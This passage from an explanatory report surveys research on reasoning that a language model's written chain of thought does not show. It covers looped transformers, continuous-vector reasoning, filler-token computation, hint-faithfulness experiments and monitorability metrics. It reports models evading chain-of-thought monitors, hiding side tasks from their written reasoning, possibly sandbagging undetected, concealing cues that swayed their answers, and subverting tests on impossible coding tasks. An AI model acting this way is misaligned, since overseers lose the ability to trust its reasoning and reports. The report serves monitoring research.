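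The gain is limited when the number of loops is fixed. A 60-layer model that runs its middle 20 layers four times goes through $60 + 3 \times 20 = 120$ layers for each token. This doubles the depth available for unwritten work, but that depth still hardly grows with the length of the text. The last part of this section describes designs that behave differently because they feed a vector from the top of the model into the next position.

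| Design | What the next position receives at the bottom | Layers in a row before the model must write |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with $L$ layers | The chosen token | $L$ |
| Looped transformer that runs $m$ of its layers $R$ times | The chosen token | $L + (R-1)m$ |
| Continuous vectors, $K$ of them before the answer | The top layer's vector | $(K+1)L$ |

*Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) reports a looped model with only 7 million parameters that solves 97.9% of a set of extremely hard sudokus and keeps improving beyond 20,000 effective steps. Ordinary looped models do not manage this. Their noisy updates overwrite correct deductions and sometimes undo a finished solution, and later loops have trouble recovering what was lost, a problem the paper calls latent overthinking. Unwritten results can therefore be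 lost even when the context stays the same. To address this, Liu's model keeps a running summary of earlier states, which lets it retain old results and accept only part of each new update.

Zhang (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, notes that an observer can decode a looped model's state after each loop into a prediction of the same next token, though earlier loops give weaker predictions. Contrasting an early prediction with the final one raised the score of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small looped model, from 61.9% to 73.3% on a mathematics competition. With this method, the models tested could run half as many loops and still match or beat the scores they got without it.

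But a list of the tokens a model favoured after each loop doesn't explain why it favoured them. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* discusses an argument by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that written reasoning is readable because pretraining on human text teaches a model to use words roughly as people do, since this helps it predict that text. The vector passed from one loop to the next isn't tied to human usage in this way.

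### What OpenAI has said about Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, *The Information* reported that Astra would use recurrent depth. The story spread quickly, partly through Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) wrote that OpenAI was about to cross a safety red line by making its models harder to monitor, possibly for only a small gain in performance. He quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who made the same charge. He also quoted Nathan Calvin, who called the technique a breakthrough in "neuralese" and said that, according to the original report, OpenAI was limiting its use of the technique.

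OpenAI has publicly described a smaller change than the reports did. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, replied that he wanted to keep confused reporting from setting off a race towards unmonitorable models. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, relays his statement that the computational depth of current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This puts an upper limit on the extra depth but does not specify the design. *Astra is hard to monitor* treats a small amount of recurrent depth as established and says that OpenAI considers its effect minimal, whereas draganover still described Astra as "reportedly" looped in December. If Pachocki's figure is right, "neuralese" is the wrong word for Astra, because a doubling of depth is far from unlimited reasoning in activations.

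OpenAI confirms the loss of monitorability. The system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, compares monitors given only the chain of thought, only actions and outputs, or both, and measures their recall, the share of misbehaviour they catch. Recall from the chain of thought alone was lower for Astra than for earlier models, partly because Astra thinks in fewer tokens and so reveals less.

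Other findings are harder to explain by brevity. When Astra was misbehaving and knew its chain of thought was being monitored, it shortened its reasoning disproportionately and sometimes evaded monitors that could see only that reasoning. OpenAI also concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform on a test in secret. In one test of hidden side tasks, Astra with guidance completed the task almost every time and kept it out of its reasoning up to roughly 10,000 tokens, but its evasion declined quickly beyond that.

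Astra's reasoning was much more controllable than that of earlier models. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instructions about its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Oddly, Astra could make itself harder to monitor when asked, but not easier.

When OpenAI gave Astra a mathematical side task that required written working, a monitor that checked both its reasoning and its actions for irrelevant mathematics detected the task every time. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra cannot conceal a chain of reasoning inside ordinary text, and that evasion is largely confined to misbehaviour that needs no chain of thought. The commentary objects that a model may write down harmless-looking steps that help with a harmful task and leave only the incriminating part unwritten. This objection seems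 right, and it means that the no-CoT horizon understates what a model could accomplish under observation.

The dispute in September was mostly about what caused the drop. Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed it to a jump in intelligence and ruled out both changes of architecture and direct training pressure on the chain of thought. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, noted, awkwardly for OpenAI, that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 position paper, led by Korbak and Balesni, that asked developers to evaluate and report this kind of change.

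*GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) describes the claims about Astra's architecture as rumours. According to 华尔街见闻's summary, Raschka argues that a stronger model needs to write out less reasoning because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. Within the GPT-5.6 family, Luna used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded that Sol was less interpretable.

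*Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this, arguing that the decline is larger than the trend in capability can explain, that nobody had predicted it, and that it occurred mainly in tests where the model had a reason to keep its reasoning from being read. The commentary adds that OpenAI had reported in March that reinforcement learning reduces controllability, but controllability was now increasing during training.

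Raschka's explanation accounts for the length of the reasoning but not for controllability, since the jump from 16.1% to 60.9% compares chains of thought of similar length. Recurrent depth doesn't explain controllability either, because there is no obvious reason why extra layers would make a model more likely to follow instructions about how to phrase its reasoning. The November study by Pachocki and colleagues gives each side some support. It links controllability to reinforcement learning and model-generated data, but it also finds that some architecture changes improve no-CoT reasoning, as critics had feared. It is still unclear how much of Astra's decline each explanation accounts for. The decline also appears outside OpenAI's own tests. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the UK institute's Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that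 make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Reasoning in continuous vectors

Some experimental models drop the written token altogether for part of their reasoning. The best known is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. It works as follows:

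1. The model reads the question and a marker that opens the latent phase.
2. It takes the top layer's vector at the last position and, instead of converting it into a token, uses it as the input embedding of the next position.
3. It runs all its layers on that vector, takes the new top vector and feeds it in again, for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A second marker closes the latent phase, and the model writes its answer in words.

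Each round adds another pass through all the model's layers, and the model feeds the top layer's output back to the bottom layer without reducing it to a token. The earlier vectors also stay in the cache, so later rounds can attend to them as they would to words.

A model needs training to use such vectors. Hao and colleagues began with examples that had full written reasoning, then replaced the first written step with one or two vectors, then replaced the first two steps, and so on. At each stage they trained the model to predict only the remaining text. The training does not specify what a vector should contain, except that it must help the model predict that text.

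Hao and colleagues tested Coconut using GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On grade-school mathematics, Coconut got 34.1% of the problems right, compared with 16.5% for a version that answered immediately and 42.9% for one that wrote out its reasoning. On a logic task that requires searching a network of invented categories, Coconut scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. They suggested that a vector can hold several possible next steps at once, while a written chain must pick one.

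Their control experiment casts doubt on that explanation for the logic task. The researchers kept the gradual training but replaced the vectors with identical filler tokens, which add hardly any serial depth, and the model still scored 96.6%. On the mathematics problems, the same replacement lowered the score from 34.1% to 24.1%. The vectors seem to have helped with the arithmetic, while most of the gain on the logic task came from the training method.

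CODI, by Shen and colleagues (2025), uses the same loop from top to bottom and a different way of training. One model learns two tasks side by side. As teacher, it writes out its reasoning and answers. As student, it produces a few continuous vectors and then answers. At the token just before the answer, the training pulls the student's activations towards the teacher's at every layer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} + \gamma\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\lVert h^{(\ell)}_{\text{teacher}} - h^{(\ell)}_{\text{student}} \right\rVert_1 .$$

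The first two terms reward correct predictions as teacher and as student, and the last measures how far the student's state is from the state that written reasoning would have produced. The student is therefore trained to reach the same state as the teacher, but it can use different steps. With GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7% on the same kind of grade-school problems, close to the 44.1% scored by a model trained to write its reasoning. When Shen and colleagues converted the vectors into their nearest tokens, they often found the intermediate results of the calculation.

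### Changing one latent step at a time

In these models, each latent step is a single vector, which an experimenter can replace while leaving the question and all the other steps unchanged. This makes it easier than in an ordinary transformer to test whether the answer depends on an intermediate result found in a vector.

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applied this to Coconut and CODI on mathematical and general reasoning tasks. The experimenters changed the value of one step, let the model continue, and observed how the later steps and the answer changed. The steps had different roles at different stages, which is evidence that they do more than add depth, since steps that only added depth should all matter about equally. A change could also affect a distant step without passing through the ones in between, because every step can attend to all the earlier ones. The output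 tended to lean towards an answer early, while the internal states settled on one only later.

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reached a more sceptical conclusion about Coconut. Shifting its vectors in various directions had little effect on the output, while doing the same to written reasoning tokens had a clear effect. On two question-answering benchmarks, the model relied on accidental patterns in the data. These results fit the filler control on the logic task, where the vectors' content hardly mattered, better than they fit the ten points the model lost on arithmetic.

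If a model gives the same answer after an experimenter corrupts one of its latent steps, it may not have used that step, or it may have recomputed the result from the question, which is still in its cache. Replacing one vector does not show which happened. The experimenter would also have to block later steps from attending to the question, or patch in the vector from a different problem.

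## Computation carried out over filler tokens

In an ordinary chain of thought, the model writes steps and computes unwritten results at the same positions, so it is hard to tell whether an answer depends on the written steps or the unwritten results. Experiments with filler tokens remove the written steps. A typical prompt gives a question, then a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, then the word "Answer:", and the model has to reply at once. If the model does better with filler because it has worked on the question at those positions, the results of that work can reach the answer only through the cached states.

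### From no benefit to a measurable one

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) report in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that in early tests, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, two leading models of 2023, scored the same with filler as when they answered immediately. The researchers trained a tiny transformer, with 34 million parameters and four layers, on a puzzle called 3SUM to find out whether a transformer could use filler at all. The model is given a list of short digit strings and must determine whether any three of them add up to a multiple of ten in every digit position. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because the first digits of the last three strings add up to 10 and so do their second digits.

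Dots can help here because the model can check each pair of strings independently. At one dot, it can add 10 and 73 digit by digit to get 83. In the next layer, at the same position, it can search the list for a string that completes 83, and find 27. It can process the other pairs at other dots at the same time, so at the answer position it only has to check whether there was a match at any dot. With lists of twelve strings, the model got every answer right with dots. Without them it got 66% right, which is close to guessing.

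To learn to use the dots, the model needed some training examples with written working. Half of its examples listed the sums of all the pairs, and the other half had dots instead. When Pfau and colleagues trained only on examples with dots, the dots brought no improvement. Written working in which each step depended on the one before didn't teach the model to use dots either, because positions that work in parallel cannot carry out a serial method. Filler may let a transformer solve more of the highly parallel problems in the class $\mathsf{TC}^0$, but only written reasoning can let it solve problems outside that class.

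Larger models have since become able to use filler tokens without any special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested 907 fairly easy competition maths problems. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them when it answered immediately and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the problem and the answer. Dots raised the score to 50%, and 300 words of lorem ipsum placeholder text raised it to 51%. On generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, filler counting to 100 raised the score from 47% to 59%, but counting to 1,000 raised it only to 56%.

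The prompt in these tests told the model that the filler would give it extra space to process the problem. A reader of the post suspected that this announcement, or some other hint that the situation called for a correct answer, might explain the gain. Greenblatt therefore varied the wording:

| What the prompt contained | Opus 4.5's score |
|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% |
| No filler, but the usual announcement of it | 45.8% |
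| Filler without any explanation | 50.4% |
| Filler described as extra space | 51.1% |
| Filler described as a distraction | 51.1% |

The wording makes little difference, and the announcement has no effect unless the filler follows. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, at least for Opus 4.5.

Stating the problem five times also brought Opus 4.5 to 51%, and in weaker models repetition worked more reliably than filler. But unlike filler, a repeated problem is meaningful text. At the start of the second copy, the model can already attend to the question at the end of the first, so it processes the opening of the problem in light of that question.

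Filler produced no measurable gain for GPT-4, GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 3, but it helps some stronger models a lot. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Filler also raised Claude Opus 4's two-hop score from 17% to 31%. The Gemini figures are less certain because users cannot turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt marked a reply wrong if it included reasoning, but there is a small chance that some replies involved reasoning that the service did not return.

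Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models and found that the benefit of filler tokens varies considerably with the model and the task. Filler in the form of counting raised Opus 4.5's score on four-digit multiplication from 72% to 82%, and GPT-5.5's from 98.5% to 100%, while GLM-5 did not improve. The most striking gain, 30 points for Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is probably inflated, because that model wrote out its reasoning against instructions in about 90% of its replies. The researchers discarded those replies, which may well have left mostly easy problems.

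### Four tasks with a known intermediate value

These scores show that filler helps, but not what the model does with it. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined the internals of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They chose tasks in which the model must find a particular intermediate value, so they knew what to look for.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
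|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | bec = 50, cad = 2bec − 21; what is 2cad − 29? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The equations also include variables irrelevant to the question, and Kimi K2 got an easier version. This task matters most for the argument, because the model cannot have memorised anything about invented variables and has to compute every intermediate value from the prompt. DeepSeek V3's net gain on two facts was small because counting filler turned 9% of all its answers from wrong to right but also turned some right answers wrong.

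Filler placed before the question gave no benefit on these tasks. The states at those dots cannot depend on later text, so they cannot contain any work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues found the same with Opus 4.5 on multiplication. Repeating the word "pause" after the question added 8.9 points, while repeating it before added 1.6, within the margin of error.

Dots, counting and the alphabet helped DeepSeek V3 about equally on the one-fact task, so changing the filler made little difference. Removing it lowered the model's score by up to 18 points. A meaningless passage can therefore help the model even when another meaningless passage would work just as well.

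Scrambled numbers or letters also helped, but the score was about ten points lower than with the same items in order. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the filler can have any content as long as the sequence does not disrupt the model. They did not test why scrambling is disruptive, but a plausible reason is that the model is also predicting the next token at every position. That takes little computation after "5 6 7", whereas in a scrambled sequence the model would keep using computation to find a pattern.

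Results for Qwen3-235B, another open model, partly fit this idea. Baherwani and colleagues found that random numbers lowered its multiplication score when the prompt had no worked examples and raised it when there were ten. Each example contained the same random sequence, so by the eleventh time the model could have copied it. However, predictability doesn't explain why counting, which helped without examples, stopped helping when there were ten.

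Filler can also change what kind of reply a model gives. Filler made of animal names lowered a newer Qwen model's multiplication score from 91% to zero because the model wrote very long replies instead of using the short answer format. Such a drop is not evidence of how well the model can compute over filler.

### What the filler positions hold

Brauer and colleagues first measured where the answer position directs its attention. With or without filler, 70 to 90% goes to the instructions and worked examples. In DeepSeek V3 without filler, attention to the question peaks at 15.8% in layer 40 of about 60. With filler, it falls to 3 or 4% in that layer, while the filler receives 13% if there are ten dots and 18% if there are a hundred. The filler positions direct 5 to 12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and late dots attend heavily to earlier ones. Information from the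 question thus reaches the answer position largely through the filler instead of directly.

Attention weights show where a position looks but not what it gets from there. The researchers therefore applied the logit lens at every layer of every filler position and checked whether the highest-scoring number was one of the values they were looking for. On the two-fact task, the first fact appeared early in the filler, the second a little later, and the sum just before the answer. Taking only the questions that DeepSeek V3 got right with ten dots, the clearest readings were as follows:

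- The first fact came top in 79% of cases at layer 50, on the label "Filler:" that precedes the dots.
- The second fact came top in 58% of cases at layer 51, on one of the dots.
- The sum came top in 88% of cases at layer 59, at the answer position.

The sum appears above and after the two facts it depends on, as the architecture requires.

When the model got the sum wrong, it usually seems to have recalled the facts but failed to add them. The two atomic numbers were the two highest-scoring numbers in 55% of wrong answers and 34% of right ones, where the sum more often took one of the top two places (22%, compared with 2% of wrong answers). The model could have failed to add the facts because they were sometimes ready too late for the remaining layers to use, or because it was bad at adding. On questions about capital cities, the model sometimes failed earlier, and the name of the city was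 missing from the states as well.

The filler states mostly hold values that the model has worked out, rather than a second copy of the question for the answer position to work on. In the system of equations above, the model has to go from 50 to 100, then to 79, 158 and finally 129. Brauer and colleagues added up the lens scores across the upper half of the layers and all the filler positions. The middle value (79 in the example) was among the five highest-scoring numbers in 95% of the problems that DeepSeek V3 solved, while the starting value, which is printed in the prompt, was among them in only 22%.

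The researchers also tested whether another language model could recover the intermediate values without seeing the question or the answer. For each question, they gave this judge the 50 highest-scoring tokens, after subtracting whatever scored highly for every question. The judge named the right values among its first two guesses in 82 to 94% of cases, depending on the task and the model. When given the list from a different question, it succeeded about 1% of the time.

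The judge's success came partly from clues other than the values themselves. On the two-fact task, it could use the names of chemical elements that also appeared in the list. When everything but the numbers was removed, its score for DeepSeek V3 fell from 82% to 36%, about the same as taking the top two numbers without a judge. The judge added nothing on the equations, which contain no such names, but the middle value was already among the top two numbers in 82% of cases, where a monitor reading only the text would have seen just a row of dots.

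### Transplanting the cached states

To test whether the model uses the values that the lens finds, Brauer and colleagues used a form of activation patching that replaces only the cached states of the filler. Take the question about Mozart, who died at 35, so that the right answer is 128. A suitable donor question would ask for Kierkegaard's age at death plus 93. He died at 42, so its answer is 135. The experiment then works like this:

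1. Run the model on the Kierkegaard question followed by 100 dots, and save the keys and values at the dots.
2. Run it on the Mozart question followed by 100 dots.
3. Replace the keys and values at the second set of dots with the saved ones, at every layer.
4. Let the model continue from "Answer:" and see where 135 ranks among all possible next tokens.

After the replacement, the answer position can still attend to the question about Mozart, but the states at the dots come from a text about Kierkegaard. If those states held nothing specific to a question, replacing them would make no difference. Over 500 such pairs, the answer to the donor question, here the one about Kierkegaard, rose from rank 96 to rank 11 in DeepSeek V3. It became the model's answer in 13% of all cases, and in 22% of those where the model had answered the donor question correctly and the original question incorrectly.

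The change in rank shows that the output depends on what the filler states contain, and that they contain something specific to the donor's question, since damage alone would not be expected to favour 135 over other wrong numbers. The rate of outright swaps shows how often the filler states can override everything else the answer position reads. They usually can't, because the model has a second route to the answer. It can still look up Mozart in the question and add 93 as it does without filler, a method that works about half the time.

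On the system of equations, the researchers paired 409 problems that had the same arithmetic but different intermediate values. The donor problem's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15, and the model gave that answer in 6.4% of cases. The model's answer changed in 35% of cases overall, usually to a number that belonged to neither problem. Inconsistent states are more likely to spoil a calculation than to replace it with another one.

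Brauer and colleagues used the two-fact task for a finer test, pairing questions that shared one element and differed in the other. They transplanted either all the filler positions or only those where the lens had detected the differing fact.

| What differed, and which positions they transplanted | Places gained by the donor's answer | Outright swaps |
|---|---|---|
| First fact, all 53 positions | 70 | 7.4% |
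| First fact, the 12 where the lens finds it | 65 | 4.4% |
| First fact, the other 41 | 12 | 0% |
| Second fact, all 53 positions | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second fact, the 16 where the lens finds it | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second fact, the other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

Most of the effect comes from a minority of the positions, the same ones identified beforehand with the lens. This is good evidence that the lens readings reflect where the model stores each fact.

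An ordinary edit from "Mozart" to "Kierkegaard" would not produce such a mixture, because the software would recompute the states at the dots. The transplant is closer to what happens in the time-saving systems that keep old states after an edit. (An experiment that recomputes the states of unchanged text comes up later.)

### One pass spread over many positions

Brauer and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek V3 goes through the steps of a calculation one dot at a time, as it would in writing. They mapped where the model held each value in the equations under three conditions, with 500 problems in each.

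Without filler, all the values appeared at the answer position, with the earlier values in lower layers and the answer near the top. With 25 dots, the values kept the same order from lower to higher layers but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its working, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

The architecture explains the difference. Once the model has written 79, it can use all the layers again to calculate 158. A dot doesn't carry a result back to the first layer, so the whole chain of calculations still has to fit into one pass through the layers. The same applies to filler that the model writes itself. Kimi K2.5, which its developer trained to reason in writing, was told not to reason in words and wrote the filler itself in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its score on the equations rose from 29% to 39% with 25 dots and to 46% with counting.

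Filler tokens give the model more positions in which to compute. Without them, it has to recall two atomic numbers and add them more or less in one place, the answer position, where the lens detects both facts only weakly. With them, it can recall each number at a separate position and use the answer position for the sum. The written and unwritten versions of the calculation are therefore arranged differently inside the model, even when both give the right answer. However, this comparison rests on averaged maps for a single task, and Brauer and colleagues do not claim that the two versions use different algorithms.

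### Gains that do not depend on the question

Filler sometimes helps even when the model does no work on the problem at the filler positions. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without worked examples, and adding a counting sequence as filler raised its score from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before the filler, including the question, the score was still 60.7%. The filler states in that condition were the same for every problem, so they could not have contained work on any particular one. The researchers suggest that the extra tokens may have changed how attention was distributed or shifted the answer to a more favourable position.

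This finding limits what one can infer from a higher score alone. It doesn't conflict with the transplant experiments, which used other models and tasks and tested the content of the states directly. But those experiments don't show how much of DeepSeek V3's gain came from work on the question. Blocking attention from the filler to the question in that model would help to show this, but neither team reports doing so.

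Qwen3-235B did seem to use filler to work on the problem in another task, which was counting the variables in a short piece of code. Animal names helped much more than Fibonacci numbers as filler. Baherwani and colleagues trained probes to predict the right answer from the average of the model's states across the filler. Guessing would give 20% accuracy, and the best probe reached 70% with animal names, 55% with Fibonacci numbers, and 57% with no filler.

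They also copied the states at all the filler positions from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers, one layer at a time. Copying at the bottom layer recovered 95% of the difference in accuracy, but this was almost guaranteed, because the states there are little more than embeddings and copying them is nearly the same as swapping the words. Recovery fell to 40% at layer 60 and disappeared by layer 70 of 94, which suggests that the information used for the answer had by then moved from the filler to the answer position. As in DeepSeek V3, this transfer seems to happen mainly in the middle layers.

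It is uncertain how much of this applies to harder tasks. Greenblatt notes that his results are compatible with filler tokens helping only with arithmetic, even on problems where people find other parts difficult. Brauer and colleagues chose tasks that divide neatly into steps, each of which yields a number or a name. The logit lens can detect such a value because the vocabulary has a token for it, or for part of it. A plan or a half-formed judgement would be harder to detect this way.

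The researchers used versions of the models with most of the weights rounded to 4 bits so that they would fit on their hardware. They repeated the two-fact readings on DeepSeek V3's original 8-bit version and found the same values at about the same strength, though the second fact was clearest four positions later. They did not repeat the transplants on the 8-bit version.

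## Influences on the answer that written reasoning omits

An ordinary chain of thought gives reasons in full sentences, so a reader may assume that those reasons led to the model's answer. Researchers can test this assumption by introducing an influence on the answer and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it.

### Hint experiments

The usual design works like this:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
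2. Ask again with a cue that has no bearing on the merits of the answer but points to a different one, and keep the cases in which the model switches.
3. Read the chain of thought in those cases to see whether it mentions the cue.

The two prompts differ only in the cue, so a switch in the answer must come from either the cue or random token sampling. To guard against chance switches, careful versions of the experiment first check that the answer is stable without the cue.

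Turpin and colleagues made the design well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Some prompts suggested a wrong answer, and in others the correct option in every worked example was (A). These cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The team reviewed 426 explanations for answers that followed a cue, and only one mentioned the cue. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which predate models trained to reason at length. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* repeated the experiment on two models with that training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

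### A passing remark and an order to conceal

Many later tests of monitoring gave the model a reason to hide something, for example by assigning it a secret side task. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, asked whether such tests are a good guide to cases where nobody has asked the model to hide anything. They gave seven reasoning models the same cues in two forms. In the implicit form, the cue was a passing detail, such as a remark that one airline had been criticised for its labour practices. In the explicit form, they told the model in the prompt to act on the cue and hide that it had done so.

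A monitor based on GPT-5 then read the chain of thought. The researchers told it exactly which cue to look for, which made the task easier than real monitoring. In a check of 120 cases, it agreed with human readers 88% of the time.

| Task | Example of a cue | Detected, implicit | Detected, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choice between two options | An airline's labour practices | 16% | 62% |
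| Rating an essay, job candidate, patient or poem | The poet is vegan | 57% | 68% |
| Very hard multiple-choice questions | The right answer is in the same position in every example | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | 60% |
| Writing code with a free choice of library | A colleague's preference | 93% | 94% |

The percentages cover only cases in which the cue had changed the model's behaviour. On the everyday choices, the implicit cue reversed 31 to 53% of decisions, depending on the model. The multiple-choice task nearly replicates Turpin and colleagues' 2023 experiment, and the outcome is nearly the same for six of the seven newer models.

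Models were easier to catch when they had orders to conceal something, partly because they had to deal with the order, which gave them more to write about. The monitor also counted it as a detection if a model wrote that the user wanted a certain option and that it would choose that option for this reason. A high detection rate with explicit prompts is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would mention a stray detail.

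For the three Claude models in the study, the monitor saw only summaries of the reasoning, because Anthropic does not release the full text. Summarising may therefore have removed some mentions of the positional cue. It can't be the main reason they are missing, since the monitor read the full reasoning of Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.7 and gpt-oss-120b and still found almost no mention of the cue.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland also tested system prompts that a developer might add with good intentions. One told the model to base its analysis on practical factors such as price and timing, not background details. Detection on the everyday choices fell from 16% to 5%, but the models switched almost as often as before. On the coding task, an instruction to treat non-engineering remarks as background noise lowered detection from 93% to 57%. A developer who judged such a prompt by reading the chains of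 thought would conclude that it had removed the bias, although it had mostly stopped the models from mentioning it.

### An omitted influence is not an omitted step

These results show that written reasoning can leave out a cause of the answer, but that cause may not involve any latent reasoning. If every worked example ends in (A), attention can carry that pattern to the answer position and raise the score of (A) directly. A remark about unpaid wages may make an airline's name less likely to follow the word "choose", as almost any unfavourable remark would.

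A model that omits an influence from one chain of thought may mention it in another. Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 chains of thought for each question and calculated faithful@k, roughly the chance that at least one of $k$ samples mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, faithful@k rose steadily with $k$, reaching close to 0.9 at $k = 16$ for Gemma 3 4B, while the two other models stayed below 0.5. When the hint came as black squares or metadata, extra samples hardly raised it. They conclude that much of what researchers have called unfaithfulness is incompleteness, at least when the hint is a professor's opinion.

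That conclusion is reasonable, but a high faithful@k is easy to reach. If each sample mentions the hint with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k .$$

For $k = 16$, a value of 0.9 requires only $p \approx 0.13$. A user or monitor normally gets one chain of thought, and at that rate about seven in eight would omit the hint. The difference between hint types is more informative. A model that sometimes writes about the professor's opinion can evidently describe that influence, but the black squares may affect its answer in a way it seldom or never describes.

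### When the model has to write

The best objection to the hint experiments is that their cues are too simple to need any reasoning. A model doesn't need to write about a cue it can respond to in a single forward pass, but when responding takes more sequential steps than its layers can provide, it has to write some of those steps down, where a monitor can read them.

Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025 in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. According to Duzan and Cooper Stickland's description of the results, influences the text did not acknowledge disappeared entirely once the model needed several steps of arithmetic to act on the cue. Emmons and colleagues also asked models to evade a monitor on tasks that required written working, and the models succeeded only when they received detailed strategies or could try repeatedly.

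Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested the argument on their own tasks by breaking the cue into a chain of facts. For example, a statement that an airline's parent company had violated wage laws might be replaced by statements that Meridian Air Group operates the airline under licence, that Meridian contracts its ground handling to Kestrel Services, and that Kestrel was fined for withholding overtime pay. The real chains were longer, and their links were scattered through the prompt. For each model, they lengthened the chain until the model could match options to facts when it reasoned in writing but not when it had to answer immediately. Six links were enough for most models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed 15.

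Fifteen is far more than the two or three facts that models could combine from memory in the tests described earlier, probably because every link here is in the prompt and the model doesn't have to retrieve anything from its weights before taking the next step. How much a model can do without writing therefore depends heavily on the kind of step, so a limit measured on one task is a poor guide to the limit on another.

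For the everyday choices, the monitor detected 12% of switches with the plain cue and 51% with the chain. The plain figure is lower than the 16% above because it covers only the cues that could be turned into chains. Detection rose most for the models with the lowest rates under the plain cue, from 6% to 76% for Opus 4.5 and from 6% to 63% for Sonnet 4.5. For Grok 3 Mini, it rose only from 31% to 33%. The chain made no real difference on the coding task, where the models already mentioned most cues.

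This supports the argument, but the monitor still missed half the switches. A model that had to trace the chain in writing should have left those steps in its text. Perhaps some models never completed the chain and just avoided an airline that appeared in the same prompt as a fine for unpaid overtime. The check with and without reasoning would not catch this, because it tested whether a model could identify the link, and a vague association can influence a choice even if the model never identifies the link. Or the model may have traced the chain in writing but given price as its reason, and the monitor accepted that reason. The text would then include the steps but omit their effect on the decision. The detection rate does not distinguish between these two explanations.

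The argument also offers less protection as models improve, because it applies only to work that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. The researchers had to make the chains more than twice as long for the two strongest Claude models as for the others.

### Predicting behaviour from an incomplete text

A monitor can work from an incomplete account of a model's reasoning if that account lets it predict whatever it is watching for. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model. For example, a model that reasons faithfully in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that can't read French.

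To score monitorability, Guan and colleagues multiply two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}.$$

TPR is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and TNR is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags every case has a g-mean² of 0, and one that flags half of the cases at random has a g-mean² of 0.25. They rejected the more common F1 score because it depends on how often the behaviour occurs, which differs between models. If a monitor correctly classifies 99% of the cases with the property and 99% of those without it, its F1 is 0.99 when half of all cases have the property and 0.66 when 1% do. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both situations.

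They need to know the truth in order to score a monitor, and they obtain it in different ways depending on the test:

- **Intervention tests** extend the hint design. In one, the prompt says that the model will not be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge of cybersecurity, and the monitor has to find evidence that this changed the answer.
- **Process tests** use problems with only a few possible routes to the solution, such as a mathematics problem that requires a particular theorem. If the model gets the answer right, the monitor looks for one of those routes in its reasoning.
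- **Outcome-property tests** use situations in which the result gives the behaviour away. If a coding task is impossible and the model's program passes every check, the model must have subverted the checks.

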